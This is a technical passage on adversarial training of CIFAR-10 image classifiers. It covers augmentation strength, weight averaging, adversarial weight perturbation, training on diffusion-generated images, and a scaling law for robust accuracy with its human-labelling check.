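Augmentation is too weak if robust overfitting still lowers robust accuracy on the held-out images by several points between the best checkpoint and the end of training. A drop of one or two points is less clear evidence. With the strong IDBH variant, the WRN-34-10 fell from 55.83 percent at its best checkpoint to 54.01 percent at the end, perhaps because settings tuned on the smaller network were too mild for it.

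Augmentation is too strong if the gap almost disappears but the best checkpoint is less robust than with a milder setting. Clean accuracy usually falls too, and robust accuracy on the augmented training images, which the training loop can log without extra computation, stays low. Some overfitting is normal at the best setting. The most robust IDBH settings still lost 0.5 points on the WRN-34-1 and 0.75 on the PreAct ResNet-18. TrivialAugment lost at most 0.2 points on either network but was less robust on both.

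If clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy rises, the network is in the second phase and the setting isn't necessarily wrong. The right amount of augmentation then depends on how much clean accuracy the application can lose.

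## Combining augmentation with weight averaging and other regularizers

Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation each add roughly 1.5 to 2 points of robust accuracy to a well-tuned augmentation, but using both adds much less than the sum of their separate gains. Averaging requires almost no extra computation, but the network remains vulnerable to robust overfitting late in training. Weight perturbation largely prevents this overfitting and adds about 8 percent to the training time.

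### How the running average works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, which takes no part in training. After every training step, the copy moves slightly towards the latest weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the latest weights, $\theta'$ for the running average and $\tau$ for the decay rate. Rebuffi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.999, so each step replaces a thousandth of the average with the latest weights.

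With a decay of $\tau$, the weights from $k$ steps ago make up a fraction $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. At a decay of 0.999, the last 1,000 steps make up 63 percent of it. With batches of 512 images, a CIFAR-10 epoch has 98 steps, so the average covers roughly the last ten epochs. With the more common batches of 128, the same decay covers only 2.6 epochs, and covering ten would take a decay of 0.99975. It is therefore safer to choose the length of the average in epochs and calculate the decay from it than to copy a decay from a paper.

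The training attack should target the latest weights, since each training step updates those, but any attack used for evaluation has to target the averaged network. The averaged network also needs its own batch normalization statistics, because the stored running mean and variance for each channel correspond to the latest weights. The code can either average these statistics as it averages the weights or recompute them from training images.

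### When averaging helps

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that weight averaging helps most when there is no robust overfitting, because successive versions of the network then stay equally robust. They first looked at a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra photographs. The extra photographs stopped the overfitting completely, and averaging still raised the network's robust accuracy.

The test with MixUp used no extra data. Without weight averaging, the MixUp network's robust accuracy under 40-step PGD didn't fall late in training, but it peaked well below that of the pad-and-crop network. With averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy rose throughout training, except for a brief drop when the learning rate changed and the average mixed very different weights. The averaged pad-and-crop network slowly lost robustness after the same change, and MixUp overtook it. An augmentation that peaks lower without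 averaging can therefore be the better choice when averaging is used.

Li and Spratling trained the same PreAct ResNet-18 with seven augmentations and measured each with and without weight averaging, so their results provide an independent check on the hypothesis. If it holds generally, the augmentations with the smallest fall should gain the most from averaging.

| Augmentation | Fall from best to end, no averaging | AutoAttack, best, no averaging | AutoAttack, best, averaged | Gain |
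|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and pad-and-crop | 5.7 | 48.21% | 49.18% | +0.97 |
| Cutout | 1.4 | 49.18% | 50.18% | +1.00 |
| CutMix | 1.6 | 49.73% | 50.57% | +0.84 |
| AutoAugment | 0.4 | 49.15% | 49.53% | +0.38 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.2 | 48.83% | 49.25% | +0.42 |
| IDBH, weak | 1.4 | 50.34% | 51.73% | +1.39 |
| IDBH, strong | 0.8 | 50.74% | 51.49% | +0.75 |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment had the smallest falls late in training and also the smallest gains from weight averaging. Several of the differences are within the variation between runs, and on the small WRN-34-1 these two augmentations gained slightly more than the baseline, so the results don't refute the hypothesis. But they show that a flat curve late in training is a poor predictor of how much averaging will add.

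In Li and Spratling's experiments, the averaged network trained with CutMix fell from 50.57 percent at the best checkpoint to 47.50 percent at the end, whereas in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments it kept improving. The two studies used different networks, losses and schedules, and may also have averaged weights over different lengths of training. Li and Spratling used batches of 128, so if they kept the decay at 0.999, their average covered about a quarter as many epochs as Rebuffi and colleagues' did.

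### Evidence that averaging acts as an ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, and it works best when they are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging does something similar with the successive versions of a single network. Suppose the average gives weights $\theta_k$ the share $a_k$. To first order,

$$\sum_k a_k f_{\theta_k}(x) \;\approx\; f_{\theta'}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta'}(x)\cdot\sum_k a_k(\theta_k-\theta') \;=\; f_{\theta'}(x).$$

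The gradient term disappears because the deviations from an average sum to zero. A single network with averaged weights then gives about the same output as the whole ensemble, provided the output is nearly linear in the weights over the range being averaged. Rebuffi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, but the best-known form of that linearity is in the input rather than the weights, so this is the weakest step of the argument.

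The direct evidence comes from three snapshots of one CutMix run without weight averaging. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. At a robust accuracy near 50 percent, this is almost a fifth of a snapshot's errors. A majority vote would correct all of them, because the other two snapshots classify those images correctly under attack. The vote could also lose images that only one snapshot gets right, so the net gain could be smaller than 888 images.

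Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks also improved robust accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on which single network is used for comparison. With pad-and-crop, the pair had 55.69 percent robust accuracy, compared with 54.44 percent for a single network with weight averaging and 53.66 percent for one without it. With CutMix, the pair had 56.35 percent, and the stated gain of 3.82 points is over a single network without weight averaging.

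If both pairs consisted of networks without averaging, the gains are 2.03 points for pad-and-crop and 3.82 for CutMix. CutMix still gains more, but by a smaller margin than the published comparison suggests. On the same assumption, one averaged CutMix network, at 57.50 percent, scores 1.15 points higher than a pair of unaveraged ones and needs half the computation at test time. With pad-and-crop, the pair scores 1.25 points higher than the single averaged network, presumably because overfitting leaves fewer good versions to average.

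A sweep over the decay rate fits this account. Robust accuracy with CutMix kept rising as the average got longer, but with pad-and-crop it peaked at a decay of 0.9925, which covers 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs. It then fell as the average included more versions of the model that had already lost robustness. The main comparison of augmentations used 0.999 throughout, so part of CutMix's advantage comes from a decay that suits it better. A fair test would also tune the decay for the pad-and-crop baseline.

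### Flatter loss surfaces

The other explanation of why averaging works is that it might lead to weights around which the loss is flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss on attacked images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used averaging to smooth the weights in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, they argue that this flattens the adversarial loss surface and so narrows the gap between training and test robustness. In one dimension, if training jumps back and forth between the two sides of a valley, the average of its positions is near the valley floor, where the loss might be flatter.

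Chen and colleagues combined averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns partly from the predictions of previously trained networks. They report that the two techniques together raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across five datasets. Li and Spratling's results suggest that distillation reduces overfitting more than averaging does. On the PreAct ResNet-18, averaging alone raised the baseline's robust accuracy at the end of training by only half a point, to 42.93 percent. Chen and colleagues' method, which Li and Spratling list under distillation, ended at 49.72 percent.

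Good evidence links flatness to robust generalization. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang moved a network's weights in random directions and attacked the images again at each point. The loss surface was flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then sharpened as the gap between training and test robustness widened. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that many methods against robust overfitting find flatter minima.

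A flat loss surface isn't enough to make a network robust. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest test robustness, because it stopped with only 60 percent robust accuracy on the training images. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, prevented the surface from sharpening during overfitting but did not stop the robust loss from rising.

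The two explanations suggest different uses for weight averaging, but they are compatible, because an average of weights can imitate an ensemble only where the network changes smoothly between those weights. If averaging mainly repaired sharp solutions, it should help pad-and-crop the most, but in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments it helped pad-and-crop among the least. That favours the ensemble explanation, though measuring the flatness of the averaged CutMix network would be a better test.

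### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes the surface flat directly. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights as well as the images, and minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|} \rho(w+v)$$

where $\rho$ is the average loss on attacked images, $v$ the change to the weights and $l$ the layer. The limit is relative to each layer's size. If a layer's weights have a norm of 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.005, the change to that layer can have a norm of at most 0.1. A fixed limit would be meaningless, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged.

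One training step works like this:

1. Attack the augmented images with PGD as usual.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that *raises* the loss on the whole batch, and scale it to the limit for each layer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these perturbed weights.
4. Subtract the perturbation again, and apply the gradient to the original weights.

A 10-step attack and the update take about eleven forward and backward passes, and AWP adds one more, which agrees with the measured overhead of about 8 percent. Extra steps in the weight attack made almost no difference.

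Random changes to the weights are a poor substitute for the adversarial changes in AWP, just as random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial attacks on images. Random changes barely affected robustness up to $\gamma = 0.3$, sixty times the size that works for AWP, and lowered it at $\gamma = 0.6$ and above.

On a WRN-34-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60 to 54.04 percent with plain adversarial training and from 53.08 to 56.17 percent with TRADES. With TRADES, it also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points. These values are slightly optimistic for both methods because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set under the attack being reported. The gain for plain adversarial training also depends on the baseline, since Li and Spratling measured 53.42 percent for it in their own code.

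AWP has a clearer advantage at the end of training. In Li and Spratling's run on the PreAct ResNet-18, robust accuracy with AWP fell only from 50.57 to 49.95 percent, while the baseline lost almost 6 points. Too large a weight perturbation causes underfitting, as overly hard augmentation does. The loss surface was flattest at $\gamma = 0.02$, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Values of $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked for both losses.

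### Consistency between attacked images

Tack and colleagues use augmentation itself as the regularizer. Their method augments each image twice at random, attacks the two results separately, and penalises the network if its predictions for the two attacked images differ:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2} L\big(f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i),y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat p_1 \,\|\, \hat p_2\big)$$

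$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two augmentations, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the perturbations found for them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far two distributions lie from their average and, unlike KL, is symmetric. Adversarially trained networks have low confidence, so the method divides the logits by 0.5 to make the predictions $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ more certain before comparing them.

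Penalties of this kind are common in ordinary training, where they compare unattacked images. Tack and colleagues tested both the ordinary penalty and their own version on a PreAct ResNet-18 with AutoAugment. The ordinary penalty raised clean accuracy from 85.41 to 88.01 percent but lowered robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.18 to 53.11 percent. Their version raised both, to 86.45 and 56.38 percent. They attribute this to the information in an attack, which most often pushes an image into the class that the network already treats as most similar, and they say the penalty makes this similarity consistent across augmentations.

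The result is less favourable under AutoAttack. Li and Spratling list the method at 49.05 percent for the best checkpoint and 48.57 percent at the end of training, while their own network with AutoAugment and no penalty had 49.15 and 48.71. The penalty may still help, because Tack and colleagues measured lower end-of-training values for the same baseline, by 1.75 points on this network and 2.60 on the WRN-34-10, and differences of that size could hide a one-point gain. On the WRN-34-10, their method had 54.08 percent at the best checkpoint and 52.36 percent at the end, compared with 45.62 for Tack and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training. Most of that gain comes from reducing robust overfitting, and AutoAugment probably accounts for much of it.

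Training on two attacked copies of each image doubles the compute per step. Tack and colleagues report nearly the same robustness with half as many steps, which brings total compute back to the baseline level.

### Separate normalization for strong augmentation

Addepalli, Jain and Babu attribute the loss of robustness under strong augmentation to a mismatch between the training and test images. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, they found that AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy against GAMA, another gradient attack, from 50.00 to 48.11 percent on a ResNet-18 and from 55.58 to 53.99 percent on a WRN-34-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

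Batch normalization is one source of the mismatch. During training, it shifts and rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, it uses averages stored from training. If many training images have altered colours and contrast, those averages come from a mixture of altered and unaltered images and don't match the test images.

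Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT) keeps two complete sets of normalization values and shares all other weights. Each training step makes one simple copy of each image, using flips and pad-and-crop, and, in the recommended setting, two more using AutoAugment. It attacks every copy separately and computes a TRADES loss for each, using one set of normalization values for the simple copy and the other for the AutoAugment copies. It also penalizes differences between the predictions with a Jensen-Shannon term. At test time the network uses only the set for simple copies. After training, the two sets differed in an early layer and were similar in a deep one, as one would expect if AutoAugment mainly changes low-level properties such as colour.

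DAJAT's penalty compares unattacked copies of an image, a design that lowered robustness in Tack and colleagues' experiments. It didn't lower robustness in DAJAT, probably because the TRADES loss already ties the prediction for each attacked image to the prediction for the unattacked one.

Addepalli, Jain and Babu report that DAJAT balances clean and robust accuracy substantially better than earlier entries on the RobustBench leaderboard, for both ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. DAJAT also uses AWP, weight averaging and a training budget that grows over time, so the leaderboard comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate normalization. Training takes less computation than TRADES with AWP, despite the three copies, because DAJAT uses two attack steps instead of ten.

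### How the gains add up with IDBH

Li and Spratling combined IDBH, their tuned augmentation scheme, with averaging and AWP. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | PreAct ResNet-18, best | PreAct ResNet-18, end | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% | 53.42% | 48.22% |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 49.99% | 55.83% | 54.01% |
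| IDBH, weak, with averaging | 51.73% | 49.88% | 57.70% | 54.10% |
| IDBH, weak, with AWP | 52.27% | 52.21% | 57.88% | 57.68% |
| IDBH, weak, with both | 52.46% | 52.52% | 58.16% | 58.13% |

On the WRN-34-10, weight averaging appears to add 1.87 points to IDBH and AWP 2.05, but using both adds only 2.33, less than the sum of 3.92. These differences are inexact because the network with IDBH alone used the strong variant, while all the combinations used the weak one. The comparison is cleaner on the PreAct ResNet-18, where the weak variant was also tested alone and reached 50.34 percent. Averaging added 1.39 points to that, AWP 1.93 and both 2.12. The gains from the two techniques evidently overlap, and the 0.2 or 0.3 points that averaging adds to AWP could be chance.

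They differ much more at the end of training. With averaging alone, the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy fell from 57.70 to 54.10 percent, about the same as IDBH without averaging. The running average discards old weights as training continues, so by the last epoch it contains only weights that have already overfitted. With AWP, the fall was 0.2 points. With averaging alone, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points while robustness fell, so it did not reveal the loss.

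Weight averaging is still the sensible first addition to an augmented baseline, since a single run produces both the latest and the averaged weights for comparison. It doesn't replace early stopping, and the checkpoint should be chosen by the averaged network's own robust accuracy on held-out images. If that accuracy still drops by several points before training ends, AWP with $\gamma = 0.005$ is the best-supported next step. The augmentation strength then needs retuning, starting from a milder setting, because AWP also makes the training images harder to fit.

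## Adding generated images to the training set

On CIFAR-10, generated images raise robust accuracy more than any transformation added to pad-and-crop. One million images from a diffusion model raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44 to 60.73 percent, and the same network reached 67.31 percent with 20 million images from a better model. The generator needs no data beyond the original 50,000 training images. The main drawback is the compute required, because the largest gains need far longer training and larger networks.

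### Extra photographs

The idea started with real images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, to the CIFAR-10 training set. These images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 predicted labels for them, called pseudo-labels. An ordinary classifier is good enough because it only has to label unattacked images. Adversarial training then teaches the new network to keep each label throughout the permitted cube around its image.

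When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with these photographs, clean accuracy rose from 84.32 to 89.42 percent and robust accuracy from 54.44 to 63.05 percent. As with the augmented images, they also looked up each photograph's nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour was a CIFAR-10 training image for 30 percent of the photographs and a test image for 29 percent. The photographs therefore lie about as close to the test set as to the training set, unlike CutMix images, most of which lie closest to a training image.

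Few applications have half a million spare photographs of the right kind, which is the reason for generating images instead.

### From the generator to the training batch

Rebuffi and colleagues used the following procedure, and later work keeps its outline.

1. **Obtain a generator** that has seen only training images. Theirs was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. They used a public copy and checked with its developers that no test images had gone into it.
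2. **Sample** many more images than needed. They drew 5 million.
3. **Label and filter** the images. An ordinary WRN-28-10 with 95.68 percent clean accuracy scored every image, and they kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes.
4. **Set the ratio** of real to generated images in each batch. They used 3 to 7, so a batch of 1,024 holds about 307 real and 717 generated images.
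5. **Train adversarially** as before, with augmentation first and the attack second. They used TRADES for 800 epochs, with a learning rate that falls smoothly to zero and a weight-averaging decay of 0.995.

Papers in this literature define an epoch as 50,000 images, regardless of the training set's size. Over 800 epochs at this ratio, each real image appears about 240 times and each generated image about 28 times.

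Public CIFAR-10 generators are usually trained on all 50,000 training images, including any that a practitioner has set aside for choosing checkpoints. The generated images may resemble these held-out images, which would make the validation results slightly too good. Training a new generator without the held-out images avoids this. The test set is unaffected either way.

A class-conditional generator takes the desired class as an input, so each image comes with a label and the classifier in step 3 is needed only for filtering, if at all. Filtering can worsen image quality as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of a standard network. Lower FID is better. Keeping the top fifth of the images improved the FID of a weak generator, a variational autoencoder called VDVAE, from 36.88 to 26.44, but worsened the DDPM's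 from 3.28 to 6.84. A likely reason is that the filter tends to keep typical examples of each class and remove unusual but good ones. Rebuffi and colleagues did not test how filtering affects robustness, so with a strong generator it is worth training once with filtering and once without.

The best ratio of real to generated images depends on the generator. In experiments that varied this ratio, every generator raised robust accuracy at its best setting. Training on the million DDPM images alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real images alone, and mixing the two worked better than either.

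### What different generators achieved

The gain in robust accuracy depended heavily on the generator. With the best ratio for each, a WRN-28-10 gained 6.29 points from DDPM images, 1.55 from BigGAN (a generative adversarial network) and 1.07 from VDVAE. Samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixel values of each class added 0.93 points, even though they look nothing like photographs.

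*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), one of the two papers into which this work later split, attributes the gains to diversity, concluding that generated samples provide more diverse augmentations than transformations of the training images do. The neighbour test supports this for the DDPM, since 22 percent of its filtered images lay closest to a training image and 20 percent to a test image. For VDVAE, 88 percent lay closest to another VDVAE image, so its samples were either too similar to each other or far from real images.

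*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* replaced the DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, which produces better images in about 20 steps. Its best network beat the previous record for training without external data by 4.58 points. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results. The EDM figures for the WRN-28-10 come from the comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

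| Added images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| 500,000 photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.42% | 63.05% |
| 1 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| 1 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| none | WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% |
| 500,000 photographs | WRN-70-16 | 90.51% | 65.88% |
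| 1 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images worked slightly better than training it with half a million real photographs. Replacing the DDPM with EDM, with the same number of images and training length, seems to add 3.2 points of robust accuracy and 5.5 points of clean accuracy. Part of this gain may come from the newer recipe's label smoothing and different learning-rate schedule.

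The run with 20 million images also trained for longer than the run with 1 million, 2,400 epochs instead of 800, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra images. Longer training alone helps slightly. With 1 million images, going from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.35 to 63.96 percent. The extra images allow much longer training without running out of new examples.

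### Why a generator fitted to the same images can help

A generator can help even when it is trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, because its design and training task build in assumptions about images that the classifier lacks. If those assumptions are good, they can substitute for extra data.

The earlier Gaussian example shows how generated data can fail to help. With one training example, each of the 3,072 weights had an error of standard deviation 5, and robust accuracy was about 1 percent. If a generator makes samples by adding fresh noise to this rough estimate of the class mean, averaging even many of them only recovers the same estimate with the same errors, so robust accuracy doesn't improve.

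Now suppose that the true mean consists of 192 blocks of 16 equal values, and that the generator's mean is constrained to have the same block structure. Fitting the generator then averages the values within each block, which reduces the error in each value from 5 to 1.25. Without the constraint, this reduction would have taken 16 training examples. A classifier trained on the generator's samples benefits from the better estimate, and its robust accuracy is close to 99 percent. A diffusion model has no such explicit constraint, but learning to remove noise probably favours regularities of natural images in a similar way.

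Rebuffi and colleagues give three conditions that together are sufficient for training on generated images to approach the best possible robust classifier, if the network and the compute are unlimited:

- The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is accurate.
- The generator rarely produces an image that acts as an attack on that classifier, meaning one that lies within epsilon of a real image but gets a different label.
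- Every real image has some chance of being generated.

The last condition is weak enough for the Gaussian samples to help, because they could in principle include any image. But with limited compute, a network would see too few of the rare realistic samples during training, so most of the generated images need to look real.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much average robustness can differ between real images and a generator's output, which it calls a proxy distribution. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class. If a real and a generated image of the same class are a distance $w$ apart, their margins can differ by at most $w$, because an attacker could first move from one image to the other. The average margins on the two sets therefore differ by no more than the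 average distance between matched pairs.

This bound explains why a generator closer to the real distribution is better, but it is too loose to give a useful number for CIFAR-10. Two different images nearly always differ in some pixel value by far more than 8 steps, so the bound is much larger than the perturbation budget. The evidence that the gains are real comes from the experiments.

### Whether CutMix still helps

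CutMix produced the largest gain among the transformations without extra images, but it adds much less when extra images are used. The table shows the change Rebuffi and colleagues measured when they added CutMix to pad-and-crop, with weight averaging in all cases.

| Dataset | Extra images | Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | WRN-28-10 | +1.90 | +3.06 |
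| CIFAR-10 | 500,000 photographs | WRN-28-10 | +0.48 | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +1.36 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | WRN-70-16 | +1.23 | +2.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500,000 photographs | WRN-70-16 | +1.72 | +0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | +1.60 | +0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +3.23 | +1.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | +3.10 | +1.35 |

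The gains on the larger CIFAR-10 network are uncertain because they are only about half a point, which is close to the spread between training runs. The gains on CIFAR-100 are more convincing.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the drop on the smaller network to its limited capacity. The network already has more varied images than it can learn from, and pasted patches make the task harder while adding little that the extra photographs don't provide. Strong augmentation causes the same underfitting in small networks. There is also less overfitting for CutMix to prevent. CutMix keeps more of its benefit on CIFAR-100, possibly because that dataset has only 500 real images per class and its generated images have less accurate labels.

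With 1 million generated images, the largest number tested in these experiments, CutMix added at most 0.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so pad-and-crop is the sensible default there. CutMix is worth one extra run if the network is as large as WRN-70-16, the dataset has few images per class, or an extra point of clean accuracy is valuable in itself.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

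Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on network size, the number of images and their quality. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. To vary the quality, they used three generators and ran one of them, EDM, for different numbers of steps. EDM's images had an FID of 35.54 with 5 steps and 1.82 with 20 steps. The best generator reached 1.65.

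All the training images were generated, and almost every one was used only once, so the effect of each additional image was as clear as possible. The fits use robust accuracy measured with a 40-step PGD attack, which gives values about one point higher than AutoAttack. The study took more than 230 training runs.

Their main fitted law predicts the lowest TRADES loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

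$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a lower limit on the loss that doesn't depend on $N$ or $D$ and rises as image quality gets worse. The negative exponent in the second term means that the loss has less room to fall with poor images, because its lower limit is higher, not that poor images are useful.

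Robust accuracy falls linearly with the loss $L$: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × $L$. Together, the two formulas give the highest accuracy possible at each level of image quality, assuming unlimited network size and unlimited images. This limit is about 76 percent at an FID of 6.79, 82 percent at 2.48, 84 percent at 1.65 and 90 percent for perfect images. If these formulas hold, a practitioner with millions of mediocre images gains more from a better generator than from generating more images.

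The law also matched two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, and they needed a more complex formula to cover those. They also excluded networks with fewer than 100 million weights that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these underfitted and did worse than predicted. The law therefore overestimates how well a small network does when trained on a very large image set.

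### Spending compute on images or on the network

With good images, the network and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate under the scaling law. If compute grows a hundredfold, each should grow about tenfold. With poor images, most of the extra compute should go into the network, according to a simpler fit, since more images of that quality add little.

In every version of their analysis, they found that the earlier record holder, a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million images, was too large for the compute used to train it. They tested this by training a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images with the same total compute. It reached 71.59 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the larger network, with 93.11 percent clean accuracy. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run after training. The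 exact size isn't critical, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10 percent more training compute to reach the same loss.

The largest run used a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It was trained on 500 million images, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and the generated images were drawn from a pool of 300 million. Clean accuracy was 93.68 percent and robust accuracy was 73.71 percent. Real images help but are no longer essential, since another network trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones reached 71.7 percent robust accuracy.

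The published coefficients give about 74 percent for the largest network, which is close to the measured value. They also predict that a network ten times as large, trained on ten times as many images of the same quality, would reach only about 78 percent while needing a hundred times the compute.

The 73.71 percent is higher than the best result Huang and colleagues got two years later, which was 72.03 percent with a vision transformer and 50 million generated images. The RobustBench leaderboard may now include newer entries, so it is worth checking before claiming a new record.

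### The plateau near 90 percent

Robust accuracy levels off at about 90 percent under the scaling law, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. To test whether this was a flaw in the law or a property of the task, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and later the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

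People's average accuracy on the attacked images was 25 points lower than on the originals. The perturbations had made the object unrecognisable in some images and added features of a different object in others, such as a dog's features on a horse. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 percent, close to the limit the law predicts.

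The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning they no longer fit their original label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. For 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49 percent and the average human accuracy about 96 percent.

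The agreement at 90 percent is suggestive, but it rests on two rough estimates. The scaling law extrapolates far beyond any network trained so far. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and it assumes that they would make no mistakes on three quarters of the images. The attack didn't cause all of their errors, since they also mislabelled roughly a tenth of the original images. AutoAttack targeted the network rather than people, so 90.46 percent doesn't measure human robustness.

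The invalid images are stronger evidence than the matching percentages. They show that a budget of 8/255 can change the true content of a small CIFAR-10 image, so 100 percent is the wrong target. A claim of robust accuracy well above 90 percent at this budget is more likely to come from a weak attack than from a better defence. Reaching that level by scale alone is also impractical, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

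Invalid images can also occur during training. In one example, the 10-step training attack turned a horse into an image that people could take for either a horse or a dog, but the label used in the loss was still "horse". How often this happens and whether removing such images would help are open questions.

### Learning from the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can also help without producing images. While it removes noise, its inner layers compute features of the image, and Huang and colleagues train the classifier to match them. For each image, they add a little noise, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the features $h$ from a middle layer. The classifier meanwhile processes the attacked version of the image. A small additional network maps the classifier's features to the same space, and the loss rewards similarity between the two:

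$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\,h(x)\big)$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $f$ gives the classifier's features, $g$ is the additional network, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. After training, the classifier runs alone, so predictions take no more computation than before.

On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 67.31 to 67.86 percent and clean accuracy from 92.44 to 93.17 percent. The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was 0.03 points, but the baseline is a single published network, so the gain is less certain than this small deviation suggests.

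The benefit was larger with fewer generated images. A WRN-34-10 trained without generated images gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 4.6 of clean accuracy, while the WRN-28-10 trained on 1 million of them for 400 epochs gained 0.7 and 1.2. The features and the images evidently contain some of the same information. The method is therefore more useful to people who lack the compute to train on 20 million images.

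In a control experiment that bears on why generated data works, they replaced the diffusion model's features with those of a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Robust accuracy with 1 million images fell from 64.09 to 62.62 percent, below the result with no added features. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to make the features useful, and the generative task itself seems to matter.

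Huang and colleagues also question the emphasis on image quality. They found that networks trained with generated images needed fewer directions in their feature space to classify well, 11 instead of 14, and suggest this is because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. This finding is compatible with the scaling study, in which better images clearly gave lower loss, but it is a reason not to treat FID as a complete measure of an image set's usefulness.

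### More data and certified robustness

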